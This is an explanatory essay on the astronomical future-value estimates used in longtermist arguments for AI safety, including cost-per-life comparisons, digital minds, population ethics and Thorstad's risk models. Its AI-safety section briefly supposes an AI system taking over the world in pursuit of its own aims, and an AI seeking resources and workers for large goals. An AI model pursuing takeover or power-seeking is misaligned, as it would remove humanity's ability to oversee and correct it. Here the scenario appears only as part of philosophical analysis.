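# Astronomical future-value figures in longtermist and AI-risk arguments

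## What are the figures, and how does the argument from them run?

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders often argue that humanity might survive for millions or billions of years and might settle other planets, in which case future people would vastly outnumber the 100 billion or so who have lived so far. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, add the moral premise that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. If both points hold, even a tiny increase in the chance of a long and good future looks more valuable than almost anything else the same money could buy. The large literature on this debate includes *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, eds., Oxford University Press, 2025), a 600-page collection.

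Artificial intelligence enters the argument because many longtermists name it as the leading danger to that future this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that the argument therefore affects how AI safety ranks as a cause against poverty, global health and climate change.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people is worth five lives. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines existential risk to cover both human extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so adding happy lives improves it. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that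 a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Someone who holds the total view will measure the loss from extinction by all the good lives the endowment could have supported, and will value a small cut in the risk by multiplying that loss by the reduction in probability.

### How many lives could the future hold?

*How many lives does the future hold?*, by the philosopher Toby Newberry (2021), is one of the few attempts to estimate that number. Newberry first considers the case in which humanity never leaves Earth. He estimates that our species would last about another million years, or 10^4 (10,000) centuries, before natural causes ended it, based on how long other mammal species have lasted and how often mass extinctions occur. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100. If the population stays at that level, multiplying it by the number of centuries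 gives about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) lives.

For the Solar System, he scales the population by energy. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplies the population by the same factor and gets 20 quintillion people (2 × 10^19). For the duration, he takes the middle of the range between one million years and the five billion that the Sun has left, which gives around 10^27 lives. For the Milky Way, he extends the duration until stars stop forming, some ten trillion years from now.

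In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) adopted these scenarios and gave each in two versions, with and without digital life. Digital life means conscious beings that run on computers, whether copied human minds or AIs. The third column below is the carrying capacity, the number of lives a region could support per century at full use.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
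|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

These numbers are very round, and a tenfold difference would not affect the argument. The duration given for the Solar System is ten times longer in the biological row than in the digital one, and Newberry's own figure for the biological case, 25 million centuries, falls between the two.

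Calculating an expected number of future lives requires a probability for every row of the table and for all the futures the table omits. Greaves and MacAskill think the details hardly matter, because the rows differ by so many orders of magnitude that the largest future to which a person gives any credence will dominate the average. If someone is 99.99% sure that biological humanity will never fill the Milky Way, the remaining 0.01% still contributes 10^-4 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives, which is 10^18 times the entire Earthbound scenario. Pessimism has a much smaller effect, since even a 50% credence that nobody will live after us only halves the expected number.

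On this basis, Greaves and MacAskill hold that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. A one-in-a-trillion credence in the biological Milky Way scenario is enough to produce that figure, and Newberry's own overall estimate is about 10^30, a million times higher. But an estimate of this kind can depend almost entirely on a future that the person making it expects not to happen. Greaves and MacAskill sympathize with this worry and also use two smaller estimates in their calculations. Their low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario and no credence in anything larger. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, excludes digital life and space settlement.

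### Bostrom and Beckstead

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge two forerunners, Nick Bostrom and Nick Beckstead. In 2003, Bostrom argued that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every delay in settling space means losing the lives that energy could have supported. Even counting only biological people, at ten billion per star, he put the loss at more than 10^13 potential lives for each second of delay.

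Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, although this sounds like a case for rushing technology forward. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Delay would therefore lose a tiny fraction of the total value, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom added that the balance changes for someone who cares mainly about people already alive, because they benefit from a great future only if it arrives in their lifetimes.

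Ten years later Bostrom valued reductions in risk directly in lives. One billion people on Earth for a billion years makes 10^16 lives of normal length, so lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is worth 10^8 lives. His larger estimate assumes minds that run on computers and comes to 10^52 lives. He gives that estimate a 1% chance of being correct, cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10^-20), and values the result at a hundred billion times a billion lives. But his inputs give 10^50 expected lives times 10^-20, which is 10^30 lives, or 10^21 times a billion. That is ten billion times the value he states. Wenzlhuemer, in *Dreaming in millennia*, a critical essay from June 2026, still quotes the smaller ratio. The understatement doesn't weaken Bostrom's case, but it is striking that such a large error affects nobody's conclusion.

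Bostrom advised maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb maxipok, meant it as an aid to setting priorities, and said it does not hold absolutely.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, argued from broader premises to a broader conclusion. His main thesis is that what matters most, in expectation, is to do what is best for the course our descendants' development takes over millions, billions and trillions of years. To value a whole history of the world, he divides it into periods such as centuries, judges how well each one goes, and adds up the scores. Four assumptions stand behind the method:

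- Period Independence: what a period contributes to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- Temporal Impartiality: a period has the same value whenever it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Beckstead defends Period Independence with a story in which world leaders decide, for the sake of future generations, to build a system that deflects asteroids. Scientists then discover that people in a now unreachable region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of those people led wonderful lives in the distant past. It would be odd to conclude that this discovery makes the system less important, yet that can follow if additional lives count for less the more lives there have already been.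 Additionality excludes the strict "person-affecting" position, on which creating a happy person is not in itself good, since the person would otherwise not have existed to miss anything. But the four assumptions do not require the total view, because they also fit a theory on which a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some threshold.

Unlike Bostrom, who counts lives, Beckstead counts years of civilization. He assigns at least a 1% probability to our descendants surviving for a billion years and, if they do, at least another 1% to their settling many stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Multiplying these gives an expected 10 billion years. Lowering existential risk by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries, whereas making the present century go twice as well worldwide would add the value of one century. He concedes that any specific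 probability here is arbitrary, but argues that going below 1% would take more certainty about the future than anyone can reasonably have.

Beckstead does not accept that the argument leads to maxipok. A lasting change in values or social norms might make the whole future 1% or 0.1% better without averting any catastrophe, and it might be much easier to achieve. Ordinary good works could matter in the same way through their ripple effects. In one deliberately speculative calculation, he supposes that completing the next 100 years of development in 99 would cut the risk of extinction by nuclear war by 10^-8, which is worth 100 years of civilization. He accepts that someone else's calculation might give a negative result. By the same reasoning, he writes that saving lives in poor countries may have substantially smaller ripple effects than saving lives in rich ones, a remark that Wenzlhuemer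 and other critics hold against the whole approach.

### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. In Greaves and MacAskill's more exact version, every option in those decisions that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The far future here starts, say, a hundred years from now, and "benefits" means expected benefits, given the information available at the time.

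The claim is about relative size. Greaves and MacAskill hold that the far-future benefits we can bring about are many times larger than the near-future ones, and they explicitly deny that the near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense. Wenzlhuemer, however, writes that in the longtermist calculus the donor of a mosquito net and the child it would have saved are "almost worthless".

They use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for doing good in the near future. They cite an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets save a life in malarial regions for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They allow that some more speculative project might do better in the short run, and they leave aside any effects of bednets on later centuries. They then need to find at least one thing society could buy that does much more good than this for the far future.

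Even 10^24 future lives would be irrelevant to our choices if the expected effects of our actions faded fast enough. Greaves and MacAskill call this possibility the washing-out hypothesis. They answer it with the idea of a persistent state, one in which the world, once there, can be expected to remain for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world has not yet settled into either. An action that changes the odds of reaching one rather than the other has effects that do not wash out. Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, because humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill treat humanity's survival as persistent too. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that surviving one century does not guarantee surviving the next.

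They assume the total view in their calculations and rank options by expected value. They argue that the conclusion also holds on several other theories of value and under various attitudes to risk. They think only one controversial assumption may be essential, and it concerns very small probabilities of very large payoffs.

The argument needs only one good option, so it leaves open how far a society should go in acting on it. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal thesis that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

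### One billion dollars for AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which AI could lock the world into a bad state. A system far more capable than humans might take over in pursuit of its own aims, or an authoritarian leader might use such a system to entrench an ideology permanently. The universe might still be populated in either case, because the AI or the regime could settle other star systems and create huge numbers of digital workers. The loss would then lie in how badly those lives went. The paper therefore includes catastrophes at least as bad as extinction, and expresses the benefit of avoiding them as an equivalent number of lives saved.

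The calculation has two inputs. Expert judgment, they report, tends to put the probability of existential catastrophe from such AI at 1–10%; in a survey of 352 leading AI researchers published in 2018 the median was 5%. They take 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. From there it is multiplication:

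1. 0.1% × 1% = 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5, the absolute reduction in existential risk that $1 billion buys.
2. $1 billion is ten million times $100, so each $100 buys a reduction of 10^-12.
3. With 10^24 future lives, that equals 10^12 lives per $100. With 10^18 it equals a million, and with 10^14 it equals 100.

The smallest result is 4,000 times what bednets achieve. On the restricted estimate, $1 billion would match bednets if it lowered existential risk by 2.5 in a billion.

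Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids. For pandemics, they start from an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the next hundred years, which spending $250 billion on health systems would cut by 1%. For asteroids, they start from a 1 in 150 million chance that an object more than 10 km across hits Earth in the same period. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would cut that risk by 5%. Finding nearly all the objects not yet detected would cost up to $1.2 billion.

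| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10^12 | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the two larger estimates all three projects beat bednets. On the smallest only AI safety does, with pandemic spending just short. (NASA's completed Spaceguard Survey, which tracked most of the large asteroids for $71 million, also comes out ahead there, at 0.05 lives per $100, but nobody can buy that again.)

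The higher a project ranks, the weaker the evidence for it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike and how much it costs to look for them, but the chances that a strike would cause extinction and that detection would prevent it are assumptions. Estimates of the pandemic risk range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. Their 0.1% figure draws on surveys, but the claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes is their own judgment, and the cost-effectiveness estimate is directly proportional to that share. If the true share were a hundred times smaller, AI safety would still be 40 times as cost-effective as bednets on the restricted estimate. If the money made catastrophe slightly more likely, the harm would be as vast as the claimed benefit. For a reader who gives no credence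 to digital minds or space settlement, AI safety is the only current project that passes the test, and it has the weakest evidence.

They reply to such doubts that uncertainty is a reason to do research. If nobody yet knows which projects work, society can pay to find out, or invest the money until a good opportunity appears. Strong longtermism would fail on grounds of tractability only if every present option had a negligible expected effect on the far future and it were almost certain that no better option would ever appear.

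The estimate also reflects spending on AI safety at the time. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill described the area as extremely neglected, citing a 2020 figure of under $30 million a year from Open Philanthropy, which they called the only major foundation focused on it. At that rate, $1 billion equaled more than thirty years of the foundation's grants in the area, and the estimate is no guide to what another $1 billion would add today. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to the argument, and are not sure that strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects.

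### Ranking AI risk without the large numbers

Some of the same philosophers have recently argued for work on catastrophic risks without relying on 10^24 lives. In the online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (March 2025), MacAskill reasoned from what Americans would pay for their own safety. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States is worth more than $1 trillion to Americans alone, without counting future generations.

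In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley regard the astronomical argument as a liability in public policy. They say it goes too far because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and a democratic government cannot act on that. They instead base the case for preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear wars on standard cost-benefit analysis.

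MacAskill has also questioned whether survival is the right target. According to a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he considers a humanity that has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve only 10% of the value it could. Removing all risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making sure that a surviving humanity does as well as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. This quantifies Beckstead's point about trajectories, and it bears on AI because a future in which people survive under a badly designed AI order could still lose most of its value. The ratio between the two gains is 36 to 1 whether the future holds 10^14 lives or 10^45. An astronomical total is needed to rank AI safety against bednets, but it doesn't help rank long-term projects whose gains are measured as shares of the same future.

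## How are digital lives counted, and can they be added up?

In 2003 Bostrom worked out how many people could live as computer programs if a civilization harnessed the stars to run them. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which ours belongs, to contain 10^13 stars. He cited estimates that a planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10^42 operations per second on the energy of one star, and that a human brain performs 10^17 or fewer. The rest is arithmetic:

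1. 10^13 stars × 10^42 operations = 10^55 operations per second.
2. 10^55 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds running at the same time.
3. At one century per life, that makes 10^38 lives per century.

Biological people, at ten billion per star, would come to only 10^23 lives per century, so moving from bodies to computers multiplies the population by 10^15. An error in any input changes the total by the same factor:

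| Change to Bostrom's inputs | Lives per century |
|---|---|
| None | 10^38 |
| Civilization reaches only the Milky Way's 10^11 stars | 10^36 |
| A brain needs 10^20 operations per second | 10^35 |
| Each star yields 10^36 operations per second | 10^32 |
| All three changes together | 10^27 |
| Biological people only | 10^23 |

Newberry estimates the number of digital people from energy use. He assumes they get 1% of the Sun's output and need 20 watts each, about what a human brain uses, which gives 10^23 people. Bostrom's inputs imply 10^25 per star, and the 1% assumption accounts for the difference. The two disagree far more about biological people. Newberry thinks the Solar System could support 2 × 10^19 of them, about two billion times Bostrom's figure for an average star, so in Newberry's estimates digital life multiplies the population by only about 10^4.

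Newberry's Milky Way scenarios show a much wider gap between digital and biological lives, a factor of a billion, but the gap is wider because of a multiplication error. He writes that he multiplies the Solar System's population by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 100 billion. This gives 2 × 10^30 people per century, but he prints 10^25, and Greaves and MacAskill copied the smaller number. With the error corrected, the biological Milky Way scenario has about 10^41 lives in total instead of 10^36.

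Newberry built a Monte Carlo model to combine the scenarios into an expected total. It draws values at random from the range for each input and averages the results. Users enter their credence in each scenario, the share of resources that will go to digital people, and how efficiently digital people use them. Newberry does not publish the credences behind his own estimate of 10^30 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of the biological Milky Way scenario would be enough to produce that estimate, using the printed figure of 10^36 lives for that scenario.

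Newberry publishes a set of inputs for "an extremely conservative reader", who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out anything larger, and expects a trillionth of all resources to go to digital people. He reports an output of 10^28 lives. But a 10^-4 chance of 10^27 lives gives an expected 10^23, and the digital share adds only a tenth of a percent to that. The result is a tenth of the 10^24 lives that Greaves and MacAskill consider the least anyone could reasonably expect.

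### Could a computer be conscious?

Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the view that consciousness is not essentially biological. In a well-known argument for this view, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. If the man's experience faded, bright red would turn to murky pink while he went on sincerely reporting bright red. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong, and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original. In the philosopher John Searle's account of the same operation, the patient goes blind and hears his own voice report, against his will, that he sees a red object.

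In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom found a gap in Chalmers's argument. Experience might diminish in amount without changing in quality, much as there is less pain when one person suffers it than when two do. The patient would then notice no difference. Bostrom still thinks Chalmers's conclusion may be right on other grounds.

Specialists are fairly confident that digital minds are possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, a 73% chance that someone will eventually create such a system, and a 65% chance that this will happen by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already find digital minds plausible or important.

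Much of the recent skepticism about AI consciousness concerns evidence from behavior. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a philosopher's skeptical overview, gives a chapter to a "mimicry argument". *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) similarly warns that a system trained on human data may reproduce the signs of consciousness without being conscious. The writer Ted Chiang points out that nobody thinks Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan are conscious when a language model writes a story about them. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*, a blog post, replies that the candidate for consciousness is whatever produces the text.

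These arguments apply more to chatbots than to the simulated brains Bostrom counted. Caviola and Saad's respondents judged brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per mind has no obvious meaning for such systems.

Doubt about whether digital people would be conscious lowers their expected number proportionally, so someone who gives consciousness a 1% chance should divide the digital figures by 100. Newberry's 10^23 digital people use only 1% of the Sun's output, while his 2 × 10^19 biological people use all of it, so a unit of energy supports about 500,000 times as many digital lives as biological ones. Using energy for digital people would therefore still yield more expected lives, unless the chance of consciousness were below about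 1 in 500,000.

### One program, how many minds?

Dividing operations by 10^17 also assumes that each additional run of a program adds a mind. Bostrom asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two. On Unification, which the philosopher Arnold Zuboff has defended, there is one experience with two physical bases.

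Bostrom's main argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, as it may be, every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause new suffering. Even if Unification were correct, it would reduce the astronomical totals only to the extent that future minds were exact duplicates, since minds with different histories would still count separately.

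Bostrom's next step further complicates the calculation, because it implies that doubling the number of operations doesn't always double the number of minds. Suppose an engineer takes a computer that runs a conscious program and slices every wire and component lengthwise, with insulation between the halves. The result is two computers and, given Duplication, two minds. But if the engineer only doubles each component and lets the signals rejoin after every step, there is still one mind, because a single logic gate does too little to support an experience. Bostrom argues that some cases in between contain a fractional number of minds, so that a machine with unreliable parts might support 0.85 of a mind.

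Current AI systems already raise a version of this problem. The chips that run language models, called GPUs, interleave the computations for many conversations. Derek Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks how many minds a cluster of GPUs could hold if each conversation's computation would be conscious on its own. He finds two coherent answers, many or at most one, and sees no clear way to choose between them.

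Several things could also count as the mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares the model, the hardware running it, a single running instance, and a "thread" that continues when one model takes over a conversation from another. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, describes an agent that creates seventeen instances of itself. The paper proposes counting AIs by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. *When Should We Protect AI?* treats every running instance as a separate subject but allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole. If a model is holding a million conversations, counting instances rather than the model gives a total a million times larger.

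The total view adds up welfare, so it does not strictly need a head count, but the speed at which digital minds run can affect the total. A simulated brain running a thousand times faster than a biological one would live through a subjective century in about five weeks, using a thousand times as many operations per second as it would at normal speed. If felt time counts, the amount of life per operation stays the same. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether objective duration counts instead. If it does, the same hardware would produce a thousand times less welfare with fast minds than with normal-speed ones, and a civilization could raise its total by slowing everyone down, which is a reason to prefer felt time.

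### How well would they live, and who would make them?

Bostrom assumed in 2003 that the lives would be worth living, reasoning that a civilization able to settle the supercluster could also provide at least minimally good conditions. Such a civilization might not do so, however. Caviola and Saad's respondents reached no consensus on whether digital welfare will be positive overall, though they leaned slightly toward thinking it will. Optimists mentioned deliberate design for well-being and minds that can modify themselves, while pessimists mentioned neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training.

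If the average digital life contained a hundredth of the welfare of a good human life, 10^38 digital lives would be worth 10^36 good human lives. If the average were below zero, a larger future would be worse, and preventing extinction from asteroids or pandemics would do astronomical harm. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the case for AI safety would still hold, because AI safety work aims to improve a vast civilization that would exist either way, and improving it would be worthwhile even if it remained worse than nothing.

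These calculations measure capacity, so they leave open whether anyone would create digital people in such numbers. Human populations don't always grow to fill the space available, as falling birth rates show. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) is one of the few attempts to estimate demand. He defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals and personality, without requiring consciousness, and concludes that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He expects consumers' interest and comfort to limit the numbers more than computing power does.

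In Shiller's median case, most of these minds are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, and demand for them depends on how many humans there are. If ten billion people had a hundred each, there would be 10^12 of them, one hundredth of Newberry's digital capacity for Earth alone. Shiller's expected number, by contrast, depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with huge populations of simulated people or digital office workers, which could exist without human customers.

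Greaves and MacAskill suggest that demand could also come from AI itself, since an AI pursuing almost any large goal, such as building temples or doing research, would benefit from more resources and a bigger workforce. This is a good reason to expect many machines, but a weaker reason to expect conscious ones, unless consciousness comes with the ability to do the work. Caviola and Saad's respondents were split on whether digital minds would arise deliberately or as a by-product.

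### The total without digital lives

Someone who rejects digital consciousness altogether can still reach an enormous total, since the biological Milky Way scenario, with 10^36 lives, is enough on its own to support Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. But that person should also put less credence in reaching the stars. Greaves and MacAskill say that digital sentience makes interstellar travel much easier, because digital beings are easier to sustain on very long journeys and can live in a wider range of environments. Newberry treats digital life and space settlement as independent and calls this conservative, since digital people would simplify settlement. The assumption is conservative when digital life is added to an estimate, but it overstates the total when digital life is removed. Suppose a person thinks settlement of the galaxy has a 1% chance with digital people and only a one in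 a billion chance without them. Removing digital life then reduces the biological scenario's contribution from 10^34 to 10^27 lives, which is still a thousand times larger than Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

Doubts about digital minds can therefore lower the estimate by many orders of magnitude and still leave a very large number of future lives. The estimate falls to the 10^14 lives of an Earthbound future only for someone who also thinks space settlement has almost no chance of happening.

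### Is it good to add happy people?

These totals matter only if additional good lives make the world better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that making people happy is morally good, but creating happy people is morally neutral. Kieran Setiya, reviewing MacAskill's work in 2022, argued that if this view is right, the longtermist's mathematics rests on a mistake.

Neutrality cannot mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as one without. If it did, adding someone at welfare level 4 and adding someone at level 5 would each be exactly as good as adding nobody, and so equally good, although adding the person at level 5 is clearly better. Defenders of neutrality therefore say that the worlds with and without the extra person are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

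Katie Steele's *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022) argues that neutrality does not rule out longtermism, because of a problem the philosopher John Broome calls greediness. In one example, two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4. Under neutrality, adding a third person at level 1 does not make things worse. Putting all three at level 3 would then be an improvement, since total welfare rises from 8 to 9 and is shared more equally. The final world is therefore not worse than the original, even though one of the original people has dropped from 4 to 3. The new life has "swallowed up" the loss. With enough new lives, much larger losses to present people can count as not bad. Gains can be swallowed up in the same way, and Steele thinks it plausible that on this view even world peace is not better than human extinction. In an abstract published by the Institute for Futures Studies (2022),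 she concludes that critics would do better to attack longtermists' empirical assumptions.

This is a serious objection to neutrality, but it does not justify multiplying the reduction in extinction risk by the number of future people. If extra lives are neutral, the 10^24 people who would otherwise never exist add nothing to the value of preventing extinction. Preventing it is still valuable because it saves people alive now. In Greaves and MacAskill's AI example, spending $1 billion lowers existential risk by 10^-5. With eight billion people alive, that saves at most 80,000 lives in expectation, or 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets achieve.

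Greaves and MacAskill again reply that an AI catastrophe may leave a vast population living badly, and that how well those people live matters on nearly every theory of population ethics. The exceptions are theories on which no two futures containing different people can be compared, which Greaves and MacAskill consider implausible for that reason. If only a tenth of the AI risk takes this form, and each person in the bad future loses the equivalent of a good life, then on the restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, $100 would still do as much good as saving ten lives, or 400 times as much as the same sum spent on bednets.

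The reply is weaker for someone who also doubts that computers can be conscious. Greaves and MacAskill expect that the population of an AI-run future might consist almost entirely of AIs. If those AIs feel nothing, an AI takeover is morally close to extinction, and neutrality applies to it too. The reply then works mainly for the authoritarian scenario, where they suggest the ruler might want a very large number of human followers.

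### Small benefits to very many people

Other critics accept that future lives have value but deny that tiny benefits to each of them add up to a duty. Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), begins with a man lying unconscious on a railway track. A bystander can stop the train, which will make the passengers late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop it, even if there are so many passengers that their delays add up to more harm than the man's death.

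Curran then describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. The research would cut each person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. In expectation it saves 50 people, 40 more than the treatment. But it raises each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment makes each patient almost certain to survive. If Arthur must compare people's claims one by one, each patient's claim is stronger, and he should pay for the treatment.

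Many philosophers allow some adding up. It seems right to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, because quadriplegia is serious enough to be relevant to death. Curran argues that long-term projects fail this test too, since a tiny chance of rescue is not relevant to near-certain death. Considering whoever would in fact die, rather than each named individual, does not rescue the case for these projects. When millions of people face separate small risks, it is almost certain that someone will die, and that person has a strong claim. But in a single catastrophe everyone dies or nobody does, so the chance that anyone has such a claim is only as high as the chance of the catastrophe. *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran's chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, extends the criticism to contractualism, which asks how we could justify our actions to each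 individual.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument would also rule out obligations that people do have. In their examples, a Briton who fights in the Second World War or a citizen who votes gives any other particular person only a tiny expected benefit, yet they hold that people are obliged to act in at least some such cases. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

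That concession matters for Arthur's patients, but less for bednets, because nobody knows in advance which children the nets will save. If protecting one child costs $5, GiveWell's figure of $4,000 per life means that 800 children are protected for each one saved. Each child's claim is a 1 in 800 chance of being saved, compared with the 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion for AI safety would offer each person at risk. The child's claim is 125 times as strong, a much smaller gap than the one Arthur faces. A theory that forbids all adding up would still favor the bednets. Under a theory that allows some, the choice would depend on whether the weaker claim is relevant to the stronger one. If it is, the size of the future again determines the answer.

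## Does a vast future make reducing risk today astronomically valuable?

Greaves and MacAskill value AI safety by multiplying a small cut in this century's risk by all the lives the future might hold. This treats surviving the next hundred years as securing everything after them. In *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, Thorstad examines how the calculation changes if the danger recurs every century. He challenges the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical value. He accepts the total view and ranks options by expected value, so his argument is meant for people who do the same.

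Many people who hold the thesis also think the risk is high. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad uses 20% per century as his pessimistic figure. He argues that high risk makes work on reducing it less valuable, even though it seems to be an obvious reason to do that work.

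### A model with constant risk

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

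If humanity survives this century, it gains the century's value, v, and then faces a future exactly like the one it faces now, worth V. Together these come to v/r, where r is the risk per century. Lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount a therefore adds av/r. Lowering it by a fraction f (a 10% cut takes it from 20% to 18%) is an absolute reduction of fr, so it adds fr × v/r = fv.

The r cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk is worth v, the value of one century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk gives us more to remove but leaves the survivors a shorter expected future. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% and only 0.005v if it is 20%.

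Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. In one case, the value of a century grows with the cube of the number of centuries elapsed, roughly as it would if settlers spread through space in every direction. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is then worth 75 billion v if the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 60.5v if it is 20%. In another case, the value of a century stays constant, but the action cuts the risk by 10% in every century. At a starting risk of 20%, that is worth only five-ninths of v.

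### The time of perils

A pessimist can still defend the astronomical value thesis by supposing that the danger is temporary. On the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Let the perilous period last N centuries, and let V_safe be the value of the future once it is over, which the simple formula gives when r is the lower, later risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

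fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

The first part is what we gain during the perils, and it never exceeds fv. In the second part, fr is the extra chance of surviving this century and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other perilous ones. With a 10% cut, two centuries at 20% and a later risk of 0.1%, the sum is 0.04v + 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk are:

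| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(His text gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but the table and the formula both give 16v.)

Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can expect a long life afterwards, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would have almost no chance of surviving, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time left. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity in the second situation.

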